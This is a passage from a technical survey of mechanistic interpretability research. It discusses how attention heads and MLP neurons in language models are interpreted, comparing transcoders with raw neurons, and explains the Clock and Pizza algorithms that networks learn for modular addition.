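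Some heads were easy to interpret. One attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after the rhyming word "dream". This is induction on sounds instead of tokens. The QK circuit matched features for the vowel, and the OV circuit copied the line break, as it would in a literal induction head.

Another head, in an early layer, had three unrelated behaviours. Researchers already knew it as a head that measures line width, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the parts of a year. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The three behaviours together covered most of the examples, and the head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for them.

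When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Explanations of individual examples, based on attention patterns and QK attributions, had wrongly suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999.

The head from the multiple-choice case had the opposite problem. On ordinary text, it seemed to help the model repeat any content that it had marked as relevant, including who was about to speak in a dialogue. But completely different features were active in each kind of text. The QK circuit mapped many of these features to similar keys, even though they were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they couldn't describe that function precisely enough to test it.

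A head in the middle of the model came closest to being fully explained on artificial text, but was difficult to explain on real text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. They could see why in the weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the QK projections, the country's query had a similarity of −0.47 with its own cities' keys, while its similarity with foreign cities' keys was close to zero.

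On ordinary text, some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". QK attribution showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a", because an earlier head had copied it there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so a mismatch explains part of the effect but not why it was so strong for Ivory Coast. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

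### Is attention the easy part?

There are good reasons to think attention is easier to understand than the MLP layers. If a head's attention pattern is held fixed, its effect on a single text is a weighted sum of copied vectors, and MLP layers have no comparably simple description. Researchers also had early success with induction heads while they were struggling to interpret neurons. But it has been much harder to describe what a head does in general, and in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues considered how attention patterns form to be the main unsolved problem.

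Luger and colleagues give three reasons why an attention head is harder to visualise than a neuron. First, a head reads from and writes to many dimensions of the residual stream, while a neuron responds to one direction and writes to one direction, so colouring each word in a text can show the neuron's activity. Second, a head combines two circuits. Third, it acts on pairs of positions across the whole context, so even a short text produces a large table.

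Unrelated behaviours in one unit also mean different things for neurons and attention heads. A neuron with three behaviours writes to the same direction every time, so later layers need other neurons to tell the behaviours apart, which is superposition. A head can write each behaviour to its own direction, so it can be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head involves superposition. Researchers can train transcoders whose units are single features to replace MLP layers, but they have no equally good replacement for attention layers.

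To deal with the many dimensions, researchers can write the QK matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which connects one query direction to one key direction. The singular value decomposition does this for any matrix. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) used it to separately describe the three strongest pieces of every head in a small Llama model. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that as Pythia trained, it generally took fewer pieces to account for attention between certain tokens. But the decomposition can't produce more pieces than the head has dimensions, and its directions must be perpendicular, so it can't fully separate features in superposition.

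A single behaviour can also involve several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained auxiliary networks to imitate an attention layer with sparse features. When each feature had to use only one head, the networks typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error as when features could span heads. This is good evidence that spreading features across heads makes the layer easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the original model has such features. A year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that could be understood only by looking at several heads together.

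Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found something close to this in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into pieces that could extend across all the heads in a layer, and allowed more pieces than the matrices had dimensions. One head in the second layer gave about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so an ordinary analysis would call it the previous-token head. But removing a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of that layer that had attended to them strongly. The same piece interacted with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, at different distances in different heads. This doesn't quite meet Luger and colleagues' standard, because each head's attention to recent tokens is visible when that head is examined alone, but it is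 strong evidence that the natural unit of a behaviour can span several heads and use only part of each.

Even when one head clearly matters for a task, its role may be hard to determine. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines a set of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B needed for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing the set. However, the head apparently did not carry the instruction to add. When Quirke moved its activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activity came from another subtraction prompt.

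## The fully connected layers inside a transformer

If a transformer reads only one token, its attention heads have no other positions to draw on, so it is close to a fully connected network. This suggests a limit on how easy transformers could be to explain.

### A transformer that reads one token

With one token, each head has a single score $s$, so the attention weight is $e^s/e^s = 1$, whatever the QK circuit contains. The head's output is then $W_O W_V x$, a fixed matrix times the input. If $A$ is the sum of these matrices over all heads in the layer, the block computes

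$$h' = (I + A)\,h, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

Leaving normalisation aside, the whole transformer is now a fully connected network with residual connections.

The argument also needs the converse, that every plain fully connected network can be written as a transformer of this kind. The construction uses a residual stream twice as wide as the network's layers, with the current activations $x$ in its second half. With enough heads, $I + A$ can be any matrix, so the attention layer can move $x$ to the first half and clear the second. The MLP layer then reads $x$ from the first half and writes $\phi(Wx)$ into the second. Each block therefore computes one layer of the plain network exactly. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves a related result, that $N$ heads are enough to reproduce any weight matrix with $N$ rows.

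Normalisation complicates this only slightly. If one coordinate of the stream always holds 100 and the squares of the others add up to at most 25, the denominator in RMSNorm varies by at most about 0.13 per cent. A larger constant reduces the variation further.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 possible one-token inputs, so a table could describe its behaviour on all of them. The argument therefore needs a transformer that accepts either arbitrary vectors or several tokens. With several tokens, a first attention layer that weights all positions equally can collect $n$ yes-or-no inputs at the last position. Huben and Morris (2023) prove in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that later heads can be made to attend only to their own position, which makes them linear again. The later blocks then form a fully connected network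 with $2^n$ possible inputs.

A method that could explain every transformer could also explain every plain fully connected network, so transformers are no easier to interpret in the worst case. ARC's 432-parameter network is a deep ReLU network when written out over its ten inputs, so some transformers that make no interesting use of attention are already beyond ARC's methods.

But we can't conclude anything from this about the networks that training produces. The argument covers every possible setting of the weights, including ones that no training run would reach, and real transformers could all be among the easy cases. It also doesn't compare two networks that have learned the same task. A fully connected network that copies a word from any of ten positions needs separate weights for each position, whereas an attention head can use the same matrices for all ten. The transformer could well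 be easier to explain on that task, even though the hardest transformer to explain is at least as hard as the hardest fully connected network.

### Neurons built from attention heads

Huben and Morris also show that attention heads can implement MLP neurons. Their construction uses SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, defined as $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$.

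Suppose that a neuron receives the number $x$. Build a head that can attend only to the current token, with score 0, and to a special extra token, with score $-x$. The softmax gives the current token a weight of

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-x}} = \sigma(x).$$

If the head copies $x$ from the current token and 0 from the extra one, its output is $x\,\sigma(x)$, which is exactly SiLU. For $x = 2$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.76. For $x = -2$, the weights swap, and the output is −0.24. ReLU would give 2 and 0 for these inputs, but $\text{SiLU}(kx)/k$ approaches ReLU as $k$ grows, with a largest error of about $0.28/k$.

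One such head replaces one neuron, so an attention-only transformer can compute whatever an ordinary transformer with SiLU layers computes. But GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, and Huben and Morris would have to add 49,152 more. The added heads also need an unusual restriction on where they may attend. Building this restriction into the weights instead would, for GPT-2, mean adding terms of more than a billion to the attention scores, which would make the model hard to train.

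Huben and Morris hoped that rewriting MLP neurons as attention heads would let methods for attention work on MLP layers. I doubt this helps much in practice, because each new head's query and value weights are the neuron's input weights and its output matrix holds the neuron's output weights. The head is therefore no easier to describe than the neuron.

### Why the MLP layers looked harder

An MLP layer is a sum over its neurons. If $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is its column of $W_2$, then, leaving out biases,

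$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

In 2021 Geva and colleagues interpreted this formula as a memory, with the $k_i$ as keys and the $v_i$ as values. Each neuron detects a pattern in the text and promotes certain words in response, according to the summary of that work in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026).

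MLP layers would be easy to read if each neuron detected one pattern, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they detect several. Researchers responded by using sparse autoencoders to look for features, but these features are hard to trace through an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Researchers would have to follow all of these neurons to find out how a feature before the layer affects one after it.

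They can measure the effect on one input, but the effect may differ on the next. In the earlier network with three neurons, for instance, the connection from $x_1$ to the output had strength 3 on one input and 2 on another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature. We can't tell from one prompt whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

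### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. It is a wider MLP that imitates the original layer's input-output map while using only a few units at a time:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

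A transcoder's formulas are nearly the same as those of a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input and so describes what the network represents at one point. A transcoder instead approximates an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it describes a step of the computation.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction $e$, which it reads, and a decoder direction $d$, which it writes. Ignoring normalisation and any layers in between, feature $i$ contributes

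$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later transcoder. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If $d_i = (1, 0.5)$ and $e_j = (0.8, -0.4)$, the connection has strength 0.6 on every input. The feature contributes 1.2 when its activation is 2 and 3 when its activation is 5. The same kind of product with the token embeddings shows which words activate a feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

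Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether these connections are informative by trying to work out what features respond to without seeing any text that activated them. For one feature, the connections pointed to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it was active on semicolons in citations that list several works, then confirmed this by looking at the texts. In a separate blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable, so transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret.

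They also compared features with neurons, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next number should be above 37. A handful of transcoder features in one GPT-2 layer recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. But they ranked the neurons by how much their activations varied between prompts, not by how much each neuron affected the answer. Later work on neurons got much better results with a different ranking.

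### Circuits of raw neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that, with two changes, circuits made of neurons could be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features. For example, roughly 200 neurons were enough for their verb test in Llama 3.1 8B.

One change was to use the units of the MLP's hidden layer as "neurons". Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which belong to the residual stream, where no single coordinate has a special status. Arora and colleagues found that switching to the hidden layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

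The other change was a better method for choosing the neurons, called RelP. Researchers often use integrated gradients, which averages a unit's effect over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. RelP runs the model as usual, but holds the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and the $\sigma(x)$ part of each SiLU fixed when calculating the slopes. It also halves the slopes wherever the model multiplies two activations. If those are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each activation by its slope would credit both with 6, for a total of 12. Halving the slopes gives each a credit of 3, for the correct total of 6. Arora and colleagues used RelP to choose the neurons, then tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

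The neurons were also interpretable in a harder task. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Unexpectedly, changing the "state" neurons never altered the top answer.

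These circuits have relatively few neurons but many connections. In the verb test, Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between those neurons to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Researchers had also chosen these tasks by hand, so it was unclear how often a few neurons would be enough on ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that were repeatedly important together across ten million prompts, again in Llama 3.1 8B. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured the group's effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence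 of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four others that are important on most text, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, so a researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

Shilov and colleagues found that groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for what at least one MLP layer contributed on 10.3 per cent of new prompts. They did so for at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. These are partial explanations, because attention and all the other MLP layers remained intact. The search may have missed groups for some of the remaining prompts, while others may depend on too many neurons for this approach to work.

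### How a gated neuron splits in two

The neurons in Llama and most other recent open models are more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u .$$

Some models use a similar function in place of SiLU. When $g$ is large and positive, $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is approximately

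$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}(g + u)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(g - u)^2 .$$

The neuron's activation is therefore strongly positive for inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$ and strongly negative for inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. For example, if $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{up}} = (0, 1)$, the input $(3, 3)$ gives an activation of 8.6, and $(3, -3)$ gives −8.6. The inputs $(-3, 3)$ and $(-3, -3)$ give only −0.4 and 0.4, because the gate's output is close to zero.

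*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. Each unit reads one direction and writes one direction, like a transcoder feature. In the models studied, large positive and large negative activations were about equally common. A researcher who looked for a single meaning in such a neuron would often find two, and might call the neuron polysemantic for that reason alone.

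### Transcoder features that are neurons

Once each half of a neuron has its own directions, it is easy to check whether a transcoder has learned something new or has copied a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and require at least 0.6 or 0.7. These are their results for one family of transcoders on Google's Gemma 3 models:

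| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, same layer | Share of activations, average over later half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The first two columns of percentages are for a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. At that layer, the share of activations rises steadily with model size, from 58 to 83 per cent. The last column uses a stricter threshold of 0.7 and shows no steady rise, so the evidence that the share grows with scale is weak. Neuron features account for around half of these transcoders' activations in later layers, but only 12 to 27 per cent on average in the earlier half of the models. Larger models have more neurons, while the transcoders all have 262,144 features, which explains much of the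 growth in neuron features' share of the dictionary.

The other features may capture structure that no single neuron represents. If they do, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should learn them too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on a layer of Gemma 3 4B with transcoders that keep only the 64 strongest features for each token. At a width of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. At a width of a million, only 22,000 had a close match, and just under half of these were neuron features.

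The result was different for the kind of transcoder in the table, which switches on each feature above its own learned threshold. With 262,144 features, about 67,000 recurred between runs, but only 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the others, which leaves a serious gap in the argument that neurons are the only stable thing transcoders find.

They also calculated how a small change in each of the layer's inputs would alter each output for a given token, and compared these slopes with the transcoder's. On a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's matrix of slopes had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's. The neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. But a feature with the wrong slopes could still help produce the right output on real text.

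Shabalin and Piotrowski tested addition in Llama 3.1 8B and found 87 features in one transcoder that write to the directions the model uses for sums. Removing all of them lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard those 24 as artefacts of training, but they must matter when the 63 are missing, because removing both groups lowered accuracy about 45 percentage points further than removing the 63 alone.

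The number of neuron features also depends on how the transcoder is trained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder at a neuron's direction instead of a random one, the share of features whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. Even an ordinary gated MLP of the same width, trained to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, recovered only 73 per cent of that layer's neurons at the 0.7 threshold. So if a transcoder has no feature for a neuron, training may have failed to find it.

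### Neurons against transcoders

To compare the two directly, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the full MLP layers with versions that kept only the most active neurons for each token. One can judge such a replacement by how well it reconstructs each layer's output, or by how closely the modified model's predictions match the original model's.

Without further training, the neurons did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B. The reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the outputs, so returning the average output every time would have given a smaller error. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix per layer to correct the result. After this, the neurons gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs much better. They found the same pattern in other models.

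This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to the model's predictions. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the correction matrices were trained to match the model's predictions as well as the layers' outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no similar tuning for the transcoders.

Neurons also did well in a test of whether a single unit can identify a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. Averaged over 113 tasks, the best neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature in all eight models. For Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored 0.854 and transcoder features scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

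Transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". They tested 1,500 phrases in Gemma 3 4B, and for 76 per cent of them, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase. For neurons, the figure was 0 per cent. On Qwen 3 4B, it was only 2.6 per cent for an ordinary transcoder and 22 per cent for one with a modified training method, so using a transcoder doesn't guarantee features this specific.

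Neurons are also still polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts that activate each of two units, then asked it which unit another excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart. A neuron may therefore have one clear meaning when it is most active and several when it is less active.

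A transcoder can help with this. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active on the word, but none responds only to "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". One transcoder has a feature that is active only on "red". The feature's decoder is approximately a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, mainly those of the red-or-transparent neuron and the colour neuron. This sum has a similarity of 0.85 to the feature, compared with 0.73 for the red-or-transparent neuron alone. The combination is easier to interpret than any of the neurons alone, although it is uncertain whether the model itself uses it as a unit.

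Raw neurons are a reasonable place to start when studying a later layer, since they need no extra training and are part of the original model. The case for transcoders is stronger in early layers, where fewer of their features correspond to individual neurons, and for rare or narrow concepts.

### Dense layers as hidden mixtures of experts

If only a few neurons or features matter on each token, an MLP layer might compute something simpler than its size suggests. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, proposes that trained MLP layers approximate a sparse mixture of experts, a layer made of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each input. Some models have such layers by design, but the hypothesis is about ordinary MLP layers, which use all their neurons for every input.

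Whether a mixture of experts needs fewer active neurons than an ordinary MLP depends on the layer's inputs. Suppose each input is one of $d$ perpendicular directions and the layer has to return it unchanged. A mixture of $d$ experts with one neuron each can do this by activating only the expert for that direction, while an ordinary MLP needs at least $d$ neurons, all of them active. Boix-Adsera proves that if the inputs instead follow a normal distribution spread equally in all directions, no mixture with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons can copy them accurately unless it has an enormous number of possible combinations of experts.

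To test the hypothesis, he trained two kinds of network to imitate the middle MLP layer of each of three small models, Pythia-70M, Gemma 270M and Pythia-410M, using activations from Wikipedia text. One kind was a smaller ordinary MLP. The other was a mixture of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, plus a small MLP that was always active. With the same number of active neurons, the mixtures imitated the layers better. For the two larger models, they sometimes matched an ordinary MLP with eight times as many active neurons.

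Boix-Adsera then repeated the experiment with normally distributed inputs that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the mixtures lost almost all of their advantage. The sparse structure therefore depends on how the layer's weights act on the inputs that the rest of the model supplies. The mean and covariance of those inputs don't capture it, which is a problem for methods that try to predict a trained layer's behaviour from those two statistics.

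The experiment is weaker evidence about how the original layer is organised. A mixture of single-neuron experts is very similar to a transcoder that keeps a fixed number of features, and it can imitate the layer's outputs without dividing the computation in the same way. Counting active neurons also leaves out the router, which scores every expert on every input. The test covers only one layer in each of three models, the largest with 410 million parameters.

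## Modular addition learned by both kinds of network

Modular addition provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of network. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $n-1$, and must output the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $n$. Hours on a clock add the same way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With $n = 59$, the answer to 40 + 30 is 11, and there are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation against all of them.

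### Adding with cosines

If the numbers 0 to 58 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are about 6.1 degrees apart, with 40 at 244.1 degrees and 30 at 183.1 degrees. These two angles add up to 427.1 degrees, which is one full turn plus 67.1 degrees, the position of 11.

A network can do this addition if it stores each angle $\theta$ as a cosine and a sine, because

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

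and a similar identity gives the sine. For 40 and 30, the right-hand side is $(-0.437)(-0.999) - (-0.899)(-0.053) = 0.389$, the cosine of 67.1 degrees. The network then gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}\right).$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers wind around the circle. In the example above, $k = 1$. The score is 1 at $c = 11$ and lower everywhere else.

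One frequency is enough in principle but not in practice. With $k = 1$, the candidates 10 and 12 both score 0.994. Other frequencies put the numbers in a different order around the circle, and 11 always has two neighbours that score 0.994. But the neighbours change. They are 31 and 50 for $k = 3$, and 4 and 18 for $k = 17$, so adding the scores for several frequencies makes 11 stand out. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a network that used frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and 44 gives the same scores as 15. With equal weight on each, some of the totals are:

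| Candidate | $k=3$ | $k=15$ | $k=17$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.95 | −0.03 | −0.24 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| 18 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 31 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.94 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 31 and 50, which both get 1.94. A network with these three frequencies has to multiply the scores by about 9 to put the right answer's logit 10 above every other logit. A network with a single frequency would have to multiply them by almost 1,800. With all 29 distinct frequencies, the right answer gets 29 and every wrong answer gets exactly −0.5.

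### The first reverse-engineered transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer with $n = 113$. The model read $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs, but got the others right only after around 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

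Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength, and the later layers used five of them. In the MLP layer's activations, they then found ten directions that closely followed the cosine and sine of the summed angle at those five frequencies.

They also tested whether the model depended on these directions. Removing the directions from the MLP activations raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the model's logits with a weighted sum of five cosine scores lowered the loss to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the formula left out mostly noise. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing all 433 neurons with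 their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked whether other networks would find the same method, which they named the Clock. They trained two one-layer transformers with $n = 59$. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they set every attention weight to the same constant, so the QK circuits had no effect and the heads could only add fixed linear functions of the two embeddings. They point out that this model amounts to a ReLU MLP.

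The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines of $a$ by those of $b$. An attention head can help with this, because its attention weights depend on the input and multiply the vectors it copies. Constant attention can only average the two points on the circle. For 40 and 30 with $k = 1$, the average lies at 213.6 degrees, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 427.1 degrees again, so the average contains the answer. The MLP layer can do the doubling with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, and its score is

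$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}\right).$$

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the circle. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides, their average is close to the centre and the network gets very little information from its direction. For 40 and 30, this happens at $k = 3$, where the factor is 0.03. The factor is 0.13 at $k = 15$ and 0.93 at $k = 17$. With these factors, the total for 11 is 1.09, and the next-highest totals are 0.93, for 4 and 18. The Pizza's margin on this pair is 0.16, compared with 1.06 for the Clock.

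The constant-attention model showed this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75 per cent. Their measure of "distance irrelevance" is near 0 if the right answer's logit depends only on $a - b$ and near 1 if $a - b$ makes no difference. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. In further runs with different mixtures of the two kinds of attention, the algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose.

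They concluded that small design changes can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms. But only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, so the two-way classification left out most of the runs.

### Formulas for fully connected networks

In January 2023, the same month as the first transformer result, Gromov published explicit weights that solve the task in a fully connected network with one hidden layer. The network squares each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron follows a single frequency, and together they cover all the frequencies. Morwani and colleagues later proved that such a solution has the largest possible margin. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) notes that their theorem requires at least $4(n-1)$ neurons, or 232 for $n = 59$, and gives a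 case in which a neuron trained alone doesn't settle on one frequency.

A solution derived by hand may differ from the one that training finds. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Gromov had shown only that trained weights were roughly single-frequency, not that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, supplied much of the missing evidence. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons with $n = 23$. Each neuron's input weights formed a cosine curve, and its output weights formed another of the same frequency, shifted by twice the phase. All 11 frequencies appeared, with the phases spread evenly around the circle. For an idealised version with perfectly even phases and squaring in place of ReLU, He and colleagues derived the output for every possible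 input:

$$\text{logit}(c) = C\left(-1 + \frac{n}{2}[c = a+b] + \frac{n}{4}[c = 2a] + \frac{n}{4}[c = 2b]\right).$$

Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds modulo $n$, and 0 otherwise. For 40 + 30 with $n = 59$, the logit is $28.5\,C$ for 11, $13.75\,C$ for the false peaks at 21 and 1, and $-C$ for every other answer. If training makes $C$ large enough, the false peaks get almost no probability.

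The formula assumes squaring, but the trained network used ReLU, so He and colleagues changed the activation function after training. With the absolute value or the square in place of ReLU, the network still got every answer right. With no activation function, its accuracy fell to 4 per cent, which is about chance. This fits their explanation that $\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals half of $x + |x|$ and the contributions from $x$ cancel when the phases are evenly spread.

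How a ReLU layer doubles the angle had been a gap in the accounts of transformers too. Yip and colleagues filled it for the constant-attention model. Ignoring a scaling factor, the neurons of one frequency together approximate an integral over all phases,

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(\tfrac{s}{2} + \phi\right)\right)\cos(t + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(s - t),$$

where $s = 2\pi k(a+b)/n$ and $t = 2\pi kc/n$. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. Its phase $\phi$ fixes the rectangle's position, and its activation, multiplied by its output weight for $c$, fixes the height.

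Yip and colleagues also made an awkward discovery. The logits of this supposed Pizza model fit the Clock formula better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. The reason was that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right),$$

which is strongest where the Pizza fails. For 40 and 30 at $k = 3$, the Pizza's first factor is 0.03, while the first factor here, with its minus sign, is 0.999.

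A plain network can produce the Clock's scores with no such correction. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives each ReLU neuron separate cosine weights for $a$ and $b$, with independent random phases, and an output phase equal to their sum. It proves that the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaged over the phases, each neuron contributes $4/(3\pi^2) \approx 0.135$ times the Clock score, whatever $a - b$ is. Scores that match the Clock's are therefore weak evidence that a network uses attention to multiply.

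### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the solutions found in fully connected networks and transformers are all versions of one algorithm. By 2025 there had seemed to be at least three different solutions. Fully connected networks used every frequency, while transformers used a handful and could implement either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

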